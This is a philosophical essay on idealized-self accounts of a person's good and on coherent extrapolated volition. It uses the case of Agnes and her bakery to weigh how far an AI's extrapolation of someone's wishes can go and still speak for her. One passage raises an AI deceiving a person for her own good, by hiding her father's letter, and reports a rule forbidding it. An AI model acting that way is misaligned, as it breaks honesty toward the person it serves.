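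Muehlhauser and Williamson adopt the evidential reading of Yudkowsky's proposal. They point out that a definition of value must give a clear and plausible answer in every case, whereas a method of finding out what someone values can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. This answers the objection that the idealized self is someone else, because another person's opinion can be good evidence if it is reliable.

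Too much change could also make an idealized self a worse judge of the actual person's life than that person is, even though it knows more. Muehlhauser and Williamson describe Sobel's "better off dead" objection, that an idealized self who has known near perfection might think its limited counterpart would be better off dead. It would be like someone judging life after severe brain damage by comparison with life before it, and so might misjudge how good the limited life is in itself.

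Sobel also considers how an idealized self could experience many lives without one affecting how it experiences the next. It might forget each life after living it, then recover all the memories at the end. He thinks this could drive the idealized self insane. A theorist could stipulate that it stays sane, but Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that perhaps anyone similar enough to the original person to serve as a standard would go mad. Someone who could stay sane might be too different from the original person to serve as one.

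Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest avoiding this problem with a kind of parliament, inspired by a proposal of Nick Bostrom's. An AI would simulate several versions of a person, extrapolated from different times in the person's life and along different paths, and let them vote and trade. No member would have to experience every life, so each would be ignorant of some. If most paths led to madness and members were chosen at random, mad members could decide the vote. The two accept that such flaws might ruin a definition of value, but they think they would still learn more about their own values by finding out how their own parliaments had voted.

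But on the evidential reading, the seats need not all go to versions of Agnes. Her brother has known her all his life, and his vote might be better evidence than that of an Agnes who had spent a thousand years forgetting the bakery. Noggle gives an everyday example of the same kind of knowledge. Jane has no wish to go skiing but would love it if she tried. He remarks that a ski trip would therefore make an excellent gift, and that much gift-giving assumes people do not always know what would benefit them. The friend who buys the trip can know Jane would love it without being Jane or resembling her.

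A defender could say that no stranger has Agnes's memories or knows from the inside how her life feels. This is a good reason to consult someone continuous with her, but continuity would then matter only as a source of information. An idealized self who had lost the memories would lose this advantage, and a stranger who got equally good information another way would have it too.

Dropping identity also helps with the problem of goodwill. Railton asks A+ to imagine being in A's position, and John Harsanyi similarly asked a spectator to rank lives by imagining being in other people's shoes. *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* argues that the spectator cannot fully imagine being in someone's place if that person has traits that matter to their welfare and that she could not acquire without changing who she is. The impartial Agnes may face this limit when she tries to imagine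 having the actual Agnes's faith. The paper proposes relying instead on *sympathy*, a care and concern for the other person that does not require imagining being them. A theorist who defines Agnes's good by her adviser's wishes cannot assume that the adviser has sympathy or goodwill without circularity. The evidential reading avoids this problem because Agnes's good does not depend on what her adviser wants.

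This solution is unavailable to anyone who thinks that desires ground a person's good, as Sobel and many full-information theorists do. Sobel answers Enoch with a comparison to tasting ice cream, which supports a version of premise 2. If we want to know which flavour Agnes likes best, we may rinse her mouth between spoonfuls, but we may not use someone else's tongue. A more discriminating taster could tell us which ice cream had better ingredients, but not which was Agnes's favourite. When wishes are supposed to make something good for a person, it matters a great deal that they express her own way of responding. Another individual's wishes can do this, but only if that individual responds as she does.

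The evidential reading also has a problem, because we can't always check whether an idealized self's advice is right. We can check a watch against better clocks, and we can check an idealized self in easy cases, such as drinking the bleach, where everyone agrees on what it should advise. But nobody has an independent measure of whether selling the bakery would be good for Agnes. Good advice about poisons and stomach upsets is weak evidence that an idealized self is reliable about faith and family, where its own values influence the answer much more.

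For an AI, asking a wise stranger may be no simpler than asking an idealized Agnes. In a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's post, Yudkowsky observes that nobody can program a computer to play chess by telling it to make good moves, because the programmer has to define a good move in terms the program can compute. "Advise Agnes as a wise stranger would" leaves wise advice similarly undefined, whereas an AI could at least begin by modelling how Agnes makes decisions and correcting the model's false beliefs. This is a practical reason to start with Agnes, and it doesn't require the corrected model to be her.

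### Advice the actual person could accept

Shemmer argues that whether your idealized self's wishes count depends on what it could justify to you. He begins by asking how you are supposed to acquire the desires it wants you to have, and his argument doesn't assume Rosati's internalism.

Suppose you are about to drink a glass of bitter lemonade, which you dislike, because you think it is gin. Your fully informed self wants you not to want it. But everything you know and care about has led you to want it, so if the desire disappeared, the change would make no sense to you. Shemmer thinks that, except in extreme cases, wishing this on you would be unreasonable and incompatible with respect for your autonomy. The informed self could instead consider what to want for you if you had all its information. But Shemmer argues that this treats you as identical to your informed self, so the theory would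 identify the informed self's good and not yours.

Shemmer asks what your informed self could reasonably want you to want once you learn of its advice. He answers that it should recommend a desire only if adopting that desire would be rational for you. You need not understand the justification yourself, as long as someone you had good reason to trust could in principle understand it. Otherwise, he says, the recommendation is an imposition rather than advice.

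This standard also makes identity less important. Shemmer imagines getting a message supposedly from your fully informed self. Before relying on the sender's authority, you would have to believe that the sender is you at a different time, is fully informed and rational, and has good reason for the advice. But if the message is a warning that your glass contains petrol, testing the liquid would justify the warning no matter who sent it. The authority of the advice then comes from your wish to stay alive and from evidence that others can check.

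Experience alone is often not enough to justify advice. Suppose you have only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and your informed self has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer thinks this preference cannot justify telling you to want vanilla unless vanilla serves something you already want or have good reason to want. You might reply that you want pleasure and would get more of it from vanilla. He answers that this reply is circular for a theorist who uses desires to explain what pleasure and well-being are.

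Even a link between the idealized self's advice and your existing desires may be impossible to verify. Shemmer imagines a gay man whose informed self is a homophobe. This self claims that a heterosexual relationship gave him a delight the actual man has felt before and would like to feel again. Nobody can compare the two feelings, so the actual man has no good reason to change his life on this basis. Shemmer adds that the informed self's preferences may keep changing, because each moment of life brings new experience. If its advice depended on those preferences, the theory would give no definite account of your good. Advice remains stable when it is based on your own desires, or those you have reason to adopt, together with publicly available information about how to satisfy them.

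By this standard, Agnes's idealized self can tell her to change suppliers, since anyone can inspect the accounts and Agnes wants the bakery to survive. Telling her to abandon her faith is much harder to justify. In Shemmer's reverse example, an informed self undergoes a religious conversion that its information permits but does not require, and then wants the actual self to convert too. It would be unreasonable for the actual self to convert merely because the informed self wants it to. An idealized Agnes who lost her faith in the same way could not justify asking the actual Agnes to give up hers. She might be able to justify it if she had found a decisive argument that Agnes's priest could understand.

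The restriction excludes a lot of good advice. In one of Shemmer's cases, you want to see the latest Bond film. It is a good action film, but watching it makes you wish you had chosen something subtler, and you have a terrible time. Your informed self knows this, and most people would say a drama would have been better for you. But no information you could have checked beforehand would have required you to change your mind, so your informed self could not reasonably have wanted you to want the drama.

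In another case, the actual man is a bigot whose informed self spent two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man and came back wanting to move to San Francisco. Most readers will think the bigot's life would go better if he lost his prejudice. But from the bigot's point of view, the island must have driven his informed self mad, and he has no reason to trust anyone who says otherwise. The rule that protects a gay man from a homophobic adviser therefore also protects the bigot from a tolerant one.

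Shemmer concludes that we must either reject this analysis of well-being or revise our intuitions about such cases. There may be a middle position. People reasonably rely on others' reports of experiences they cannot inspect, as when a patient trusts reports that an anaesthetic works. If your informed self had recommended twenty films and you had enjoyed them all, and you wanted to enjoy yourself, you would have good reason to follow its advice about the twenty-first. This would address the Bond film case, but it relies on an appeal to enjoyment that Shemmer says the desire theorist cannot make. It would also give the same authority to a film critic with an equally good record. And it would not help the bigot, who would reject the advice before he could test it.

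Yudkowsky's notion of distance treats the difficulty of explaining a wish to the present self as a matter of degree. Shemmer's standard is stricter, but it limits what an idealized self may recommend, not how much she may differ from you. The impartial Agnes could be far more intelligent than the actual Agnes and still give acceptable advice about the accounts.

None of the three replies needs the idealized self to be numerically identical to you, but they differ in what they require instead.

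| | Her wishes describe your dispositions | Her wishes are evidence about your good | She could justify her advice to you |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Not required | Not required | Not required for advice that others can check |
| Continuity | Not required, though a gradual history may help show that the wish comes from you | Useful only as a source of information | Not required for advice that others can check |
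| Shared core values | Required if Noggle is right | Not required, but she must understand yours | Not required, but her advice must serve desires you have or have reason to adopt |
| Main requirement | Facts about you now explain the wish | Reliability | A reason that you, or someone you have good reason to trust, could understand |
| Change allowed | Enough to let you respond to new things, but not so much that it supplies the response | Any amount that leaves her a reliable judge of your life | Any amount in her, but only changes in your desires that she could justify |

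## How far extrapolation can go and still speak for the person

If Agnes's adviser must justify every recommendation to her, the adviser can suggest very little that Agnes would find strange, but an adviser who doesn't have to justify anything can suggest anything. In his 2004 proposal for AI, Yudkowsky looked for a position in between by measuring how far an extrapolated wish lies from the person it began with and giving more distant wishes less power. The proposal concerns humanity as a whole, and much of the later argument is about whether different people's extrapolated wishes would agree. But it starts with the case of one man, and people now often use Yudkowsky's term, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), for what a single idealized person would want.

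### Fred's boxes and Fred's AI

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for box A his *decision*, and says that his *volition* is to have box B. A friend who knew where the diamond was could tell Fred, open both boxes, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make the mistake so that he learns to choose more carefully. Knowing Fred's volition doesn't settle which of these the friend should do. The Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the actual Fred that people simply say Fred wants box B.

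Yudkowsky's Fred, a hunter-gatherer, would need years of education to help design an AI. He would also have to face moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and perhaps become smarter. Along the way, he would reject many of his people's beliefs. Yudkowsky leaves open whether today's Fred would recognize any of the Freds he might become.

Today's Fred could probably accept a later Fred as himself some years on, because the later Fred would remember growing up on the islands. But he might still recognize nothing of his own in what the later Fred wants an AI to do. Continuity helps Fred recognize the person, but an extrapolation meant to speak for him has to produce wishes he recognizes as his own.

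A question can be far from anything Fred has thought about and still be answerable without imagining a Fred very different from the actual one. Yudkowsky points out that Fred doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but still wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips. Similarly, Agnes knows nothing about commercial leases, but a lawyer can already tell which lease to refuse from her wish to keep the bakery open.

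Yudkowsky's definition of "thought faster" also covers thinking smarter, which accounts for part of the change in Fred. Someone who agreed to be extrapolated because it sounded like a long afternoon of reflection might not have agreed to be given a more powerful mind. Yudkowsky accepts that the change has a downside, which he counts as distance.

### Short, medium and long distance

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the present self, and how firm the steps leading to the wish are. At zero distance is the person's actual decision. Yudkowsky describes three ranges beyond it:

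- At short distance, the person would readily agree with the wish if someone explained it.
- At medium distance, the person would need extended education and argument, after which the wish would seem obvious in retrospect.
- At long distance, the present self finds the wish incomprehensible, and not merely outrageous or annoying.

Yudkowsky adds two other measures. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, and *muddle* is how self-contradictory it is. If Agnes would keep her faith after reading theology first but lose it after reading economics first, her extrapolated wishes about the church have a lot of spread, even if each is easy to explain. He later said that when an extrapolation could have several outcomes, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not try to decide for itself.

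In Yudkowsky's example of medium distance, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI inspecting Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and has made up the reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the AI extrapolates a Fred with less hatred, that Fred is horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. He suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, we would see this as a short-distance case, no different from finding out about box B. If he is right, distance depends partly on which changes people are used to.

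Agnes's temper is like Fred's hatred because she already wants to be patient. But wanting to be a better person may not determine much about what that person would do. Agnes, for example, may never have considered whether a patient woman would keep employing a girl who steals from the till. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* raises this problem for AI advisers that steer users toward the people they wish to be, because a user's picture of that person may be incomplete or incoherent.

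Writers still disagree about how much of a person's cruelty would disappear in this way. Oliver Habryka's *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, argues that even Putin would probably want a world full of flourishing people if he became wiser and no longer had to fight to stay in power. Habryka thinks that much of what looks like evil in such leaders comes from what they must do to keep their position. One commenter replied that a zealot may begin by wanting sinners to burn because God wills it and end up wanting it for its own sake, in which case he could go on wanting it after he stopped believing in God. Agnes's attachment to the bakery could be of either kind. If she keeps it open only because she thinks her father wanted her to, a letter from him saying otherwise could end the attachment with little extrapolation. If she has come to love the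 place for itself, her character would have to change before she stopped.

Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life, a helpful person should extrapolate someone else's wishes only a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision, because people extrapolate each other's wishes badly and have an evolved tendency to meddle in other people's lives for their supposed good. Yudkowsky doesn't apply the same rule to a superintelligence. If someone gave Fred a genie that warned him about a fatal wish but granted it because he insisted, Yudkowsky thinks that would be morally close to murdering him.

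Whether an AI should have this extra freedom depends on the reason for the everyday rule. If humans should stop early because they guess badly, an AI that guesses well may go further. But if they should stop because Fred has authority over his own life, as Dworkin would say, accuracy doesn't help much, because even a perfect forecast of what Fred would say after ten years of schooling is a forecast of something he hasn't said. Better prediction makes the steps of an extrapolation more reliable, but it doesn't make the resulting wish easier to explain to him.

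### "Stop" and "do this"

Yudkowsky wants to give even remote selves some weight. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason for an AI to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to prevent them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. As future selves become more remote, their requests for action should lose weight much faster than their objections.

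He gives no rates, but suppose that each further stage of extrapolation halves the force of a "do this" and reduces the force of a "stop" by a tenth. After five stages, the "do this" has about 3 percent of its original force and the "stop" has 59 percent. After ten, they have 0.1 percent and 35 percent.

The cheesecake example suggests a justification. If the remote selves are right, people can start eating more cheesecake later, but they may be unable to recover what they have destroyed. Wrongly obeying a "stop" usually just causes a delay, while following mistaken advice to act can destroy something irreplaceable. Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* gives another reason, though he doesn't discuss this rule. He expects his possible idealized selves to disagree about what is best but to agree in rejecting many things, such as a life spent eating bricks. If that is right,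 warnings from remote selves will often be more reliable than their positive advice.

The rule needs some care, because anyone can reword a "do this" as a "stop". The last version of Agnes could say "stop running the bakery" instead of "sell it". Yudkowsky says it takes less influence to rule out a narrow range of possible futures than to steer into one, but the reworded advice still qualifies, since it rules out only the fairly narrow range in which Agnes keeps the bakery. The rule protects Agnes only if a "stop" has to be a warning against something hard to undo. We would then have to take seriously a remote Agnes who objected to a sale, but not one who demanded it. On this reading, however, the rule favours a person's existing arrangements, which suits Agnes better than Babbitt's deferential wife, because the wife's existing arrangements are the problem.

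Yudkowsky also describes the remote self's warning as a prediction of regret. But an idealized Agnes who never exists won't regret anything, so her warning can only be evidence that a sale would be a mistake.

### A self with a brain the size of a galaxy

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 essay examines the view that what is valuable for someone is whatever an idealized version of them would value. This view had been his best guess about ethics. He observes that philosophers treat "full information" as if an ordinary human could have it after modest improvements. He thinks a being with full information would be more like a god, so he imagines Galaxy Joe, a version of himself with an optimal brain the size of a galaxy.

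Galaxy Joe shows Carlsmith its ideal world, in which complex patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines, computing something humans have no concept of. Galaxy Joe tentatively compares it to happiness, then to abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, Galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith can create either this world or one of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see for himself what is good about the puppies, but Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing them would be an enormous mistake.

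Carlsmith is not sure why it would matter to the view he is examining if no such being could be him. What is valuable for him could depend on Galaxy Joe's attitudes even if they are not the same person, and he suggests that some form of psychological continuity might be the important relation. He can accept premise 1 of the different-person objection, that the idealized self is not you, and still reject premise 2, that its wishes then have no special standing.

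Carlsmith has other reasons to doubt the authority of Galaxy Joe, his idealized self. By stipulation, he would agree with Galaxy Joe if he went through the process that created it. But enough rewiring could also turn him into a being that wanted to maximize suffering, and he would then agree with that being. He needs some way to tell a good process from a bad one. If he judges processes by his present opinions about idealization, nothing can correct those opinions. If he judges them by his idealized opinions, nearly any process can pass, because brainwashed people can approve of their own brainwashing.

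Carlsmith also asks what an ant or a rock would value if it had full information. One could enlarge an ant's mind until it was godlike, but it seems strange to treat the result as an authority on what the ant truly values. He asks if someone deciding whether to put down a dog should consult a galaxy-sized mind that used to be the dog and, if not, what makes humans different. He calls this a hazy worry rather than a precise objection.

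The worry counts against his own suggestion about continuity. Technicians could enlarge the ant's mind so gradually that each stage overlapped almost entirely with the one before, but the last stage would still seem a poor guide to what is good for an ant. So an unbroken chain of overlapping stages isn't enough to give a remote self authority.

A defender of idealization could answer that Agnes, unlike an ant, already corrects herself. She sometimes wonders what she would think if she were calmer or knew more, and changes her plans when she finds out, so consulting a better-informed Agnes continues what she already does. This is a good answer for cases like the cheating supplier. But it supports idealization only as far as her habit of self-correction goes, and that habit doesn't commit her to obeying a mind she cannot understand.

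Carlsmith's own trust in idealized versions of himself fades gradually. He sometimes imagines a ghost version of himself that can go anywhere and observe anything but is not much smarter than he is. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He then imagines the ghost copying itself, building a civilization and experimenting with new kinds of mind. He would defer to the early members of this civilization, but he loses confidence in the values of later members as they become harder to understand. He concludes that idealized selves are only candidate advisers, and that each of us has to choose which of them to follow. When a friend worried that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self.

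### Three limits tried on Agnes

Even if Agnes has to choose her own advisers, she needs to know when to stop listening to them. She could give an idealized self's wishes less weight the more distant that self is from her. She could follow an extrapolation only as long as the self at each small step approves the next. Or she could stop when her present self can no longer follow the explanation. The table applies these limits to four wishes that different idealized Agneses might have.

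| Wish and reason | Discount by distance | Approval at each step | Explanation to the present Agnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change suppliers, because the accounts show that she is being cheated | Nearly full weight | Allowed | Allowed |
| Apologize to the girl at the counter, after gaining enough sympathy to feel what shouting does to her | Some weight lost | Allowed, since Agnes wants to be patient | Doubtful, since the words may not convey the feeling |
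| Leave the church, after centuries of small changes of mind | Little weight | Allowed if every stage approved | Allowed only if she could follow the reasons now |
| Sell the bakery, for a reason that only a vastly larger mind can grasp | Almost no weight | Allowed if every stage approved | Blocked |

### Discounting by distance

How far an idealized self's wish is from the actual person depends on the reason for the wish as much as on the wish itself. "Sell the bakery" is close to the person if the reason is that the building is about to collapse, and far from them if the reason resembles Galaxy Joe's. If an AI reported only the recommendation, the person couldn't tell which kind of reason was behind it.

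A simple discount also fails when the remote self cares enough. If a wish at long distance counts for a thousandth as much as one at short distance, a remote self can cancel the discount by claiming the matter is a million times as important, which is roughly what Galaxy Joe says about the puppies. Yudkowsky partly avoids this by demanding much higher standards of predictability and coherence before anyone acts on a remote "do this", which works more like a threshold than a multiplier.

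The rule in *Position* that extrapolated wishes may not override honesty applies however far the idealized self is from the actual person. It would forbid deceiving Agnes for her own good even if her idealized self endorsed it, for example by hiding a letter in which her father regretted leaving her the shop. This protects Agnes from some of what a distant idealized self might ask for, but it doesn't help her decide whether that self speaks for her.

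*Eigenism* (2026), which proposes an ethics for humans and AIs to share, bases discounting on identity. It treats a self as a pattern, and holds that a person gains less from a later benefit they chose when the later self is less connected to them. Someone who abandons their deepest values for money, status or comfort commits "self-betrayal", because too much of the pattern is gone for the rewards to go to the person who made the sacrifice. On this view, the last Agnes's relief at being free of the shop would be only a small gain to the actual Agnes. That is a reason to discount the later woman's happiness, but she could still be right about the supplier even if she is barely connected to Agnes.

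### Letting each step approve the next

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) outlines a precise goal for an AI that works out what is valuable instead of receiving a list, an approach the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect. Paul Christiano did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, he made the more modest proposal that we might advance in small steps, with each self approving the next, but shouldn't trust a process merely because its final product approves of it.

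Christiano expects this method to work well at the start, when the steps remove obvious obstacles such as constant danger or destructive conflict. He thinks it soon loses much of its value, because after people have dealt with the urgent problems, they still have to decide which further idealizations are best. He also warns that even early steps involve value judgments, since a person's desires conflict and a change can shift the balance between them. For example, if Agnes approves a month's rest, she may come back fonder of quiet and less fond of working beside her brother.

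A chain of approvals secures continuity but not connectedness. In the simplified model of a hundred features, twenty-two small replacements left fewer than ten of the originals, and Agnes could have approved every one. The same thing can happen to a single value. Suppose each change she accepts weakens her faith by a twentieth of its current strength. After fourteen changes she would have less than half of it, and after forty-five less than a tenth. By the last change she has so little faith left that she sees little to lose by approving it, but she never agreed to the whole series when she approved the first.

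One commenter on the May 2026 LessWrong post *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* compares this danger to Murder-Gandhi, a thought experiment in which Gandhi accepts payment for a series of pills that each make him slightly more willing to kill. Another suggests trying each change for a while and then undoing it, so that the unchanged person can read a record of the trial and decide whether to make the change permanent. Short trials would catch a change with an obvious and terrible side effect, but slow drift would show up only in long trials, or if the person kept a copy of roughly their original self to approve every major change.

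Keeping a copy of today's Agnes is the better protection against drift. If she can compare the result of each change with herself and veto it, small losses can no longer add up unnoticed. But she has to understand selves increasingly unlike her, which brings back the problem of explanation. As one commenter points out, a much smarter, evil later self might also be able to talk her into anything.

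Approval can also come afterward, from the changed self. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that an AI should act only in ways that the person would endorse at the end, and expresses the degree of endorsement as J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T). Here τ is the course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at the final time T, and D_refl is how far someone with those preferences would support τ. This is a sensible check on an AI that satisfies people's impulses and leaves them with regrets, but it is much too easy to pass as a test of whether a changed self speaks for the original. The Agnes who sees her attachment to the shop as grief that went on too long would probably give a high score to the events that made her think so.

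Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* blocks that result by tying what is right for a person to the mind they have at one moment. If a pill made someone want to kill people, killing would not become right, because the extrapolation starts from her mind without the pill. It can include arguments that would change her mind, as long as they don't hack her brain, as certain rotating spiral patterns might. To tell valid arguments from things that merely change her mind, the theory relies on conditions that she herself would endorse. Agnes can easily apply such conditions to a pill or a spiral, but less easily to ten years in the company of charming atheists.

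A comment on the 2014 LessWrong post *CEV* proposes two questions about a heroin addict's craving: would an earlier version of the person want the desire removed, and would a later version who had lost it, but had changed in almost no other way, call that an improvement? This test would remove Agnes's temper, which she has wanted to lose for years and wouldn't miss, but would probably spare her faith, because her younger self would have objected to losing it. The test doesn't help with mistakes that both versions share. A Roman slaveholder's younger self would have seen nothing wrong with owning slaves, and a slightly altered later self might not have either.

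### Stopping where explanation fails

Limiting extrapolation to what can be explained to the actual Agnes leaves the decision with her. Shemmer sets a strict version of this limit by requiring that an idealized self be able to justify its advice. Yudkowsky's boundary between medium and long distance is a looser version, which rules out Galaxy Joe's world of light but allows Fred's repudiation of murder.

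The looser version has a difficulty, because a wish at medium distance becomes obvious only after extended education and argument, and by then the person is no longer quite the one who began. If Agnes studies economics for five years and then sees why she should leave the church, the explanation has convinced only a later Agnes. Another course might have made staying seem equally obvious. If the *present* self is to set the limit, the test must be what she could follow before the course begins, and that permits much less.

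It may permit too little. It might exclude the sympathy Agnes needs to understand how her shouting feels. Yet gaining that sympathy would be a small change in a direction she already wants, and most people would call it learning. One of the May 2026 commenters says that an ancient Roman should have wanted to keep open the option of abolishing slavery, however weird it seemed at first. Many Romans might have fully understood the argument for abolition and still found its conclusion absurd.

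*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in people's moral preferences to work out which ones an AI should follow. Ideally, the AI should take account of a change that happens because someone has thought about all the information and formed a settled view, but it might ignore judgments that are merely unstable. This distinction depends on what caused the change, which a test of explanation doesn't examine. A change like Agnes's new sympathy can come from good reflection and still be hard to explain beforehand.

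Something easy to explain can also lead a person astray. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He may regard the book as a kind of brainwashing before reading it, but he would regard it as an insight afterwards. He can understand the book, but he can't tell from that which description is right.

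None of the limits stops extrapolation at the right point by itself, but they fail in different ways, so Agnes might use more than one. She could extrapolate in small steps, compare each major result with herself as she is today, and treat anything she can't follow as a possible warning but never as an instruction. This would let her gain some sympathy for the girl at the counter, provided she agreed to try something she couldn't fully imagine. She would still miss any improvement she would want only after becoming a very different person.

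How much Agnes should mind if extrapolation goes too far may depend on the question. Lukas Gloor, another commenter on Carlsmith's essay, argues that people who are unsure of their values have more to gain from open-ended reflection, while people with firm convictions also have something to lose. Agnes is unsure whether to close her bakery's shop front and doesn't feel strongly about it, so she can safely let a remote self think about that for a thousand years. Her faith is a firm conviction, so she might ask for a kind of reflection that leaves it alone. However, Gloor's advice protects firm convictions whether or not they are true. It may also be hard to keep the two questions separate, since a self that reflects for a thousand years will probably think about more than the bakery.
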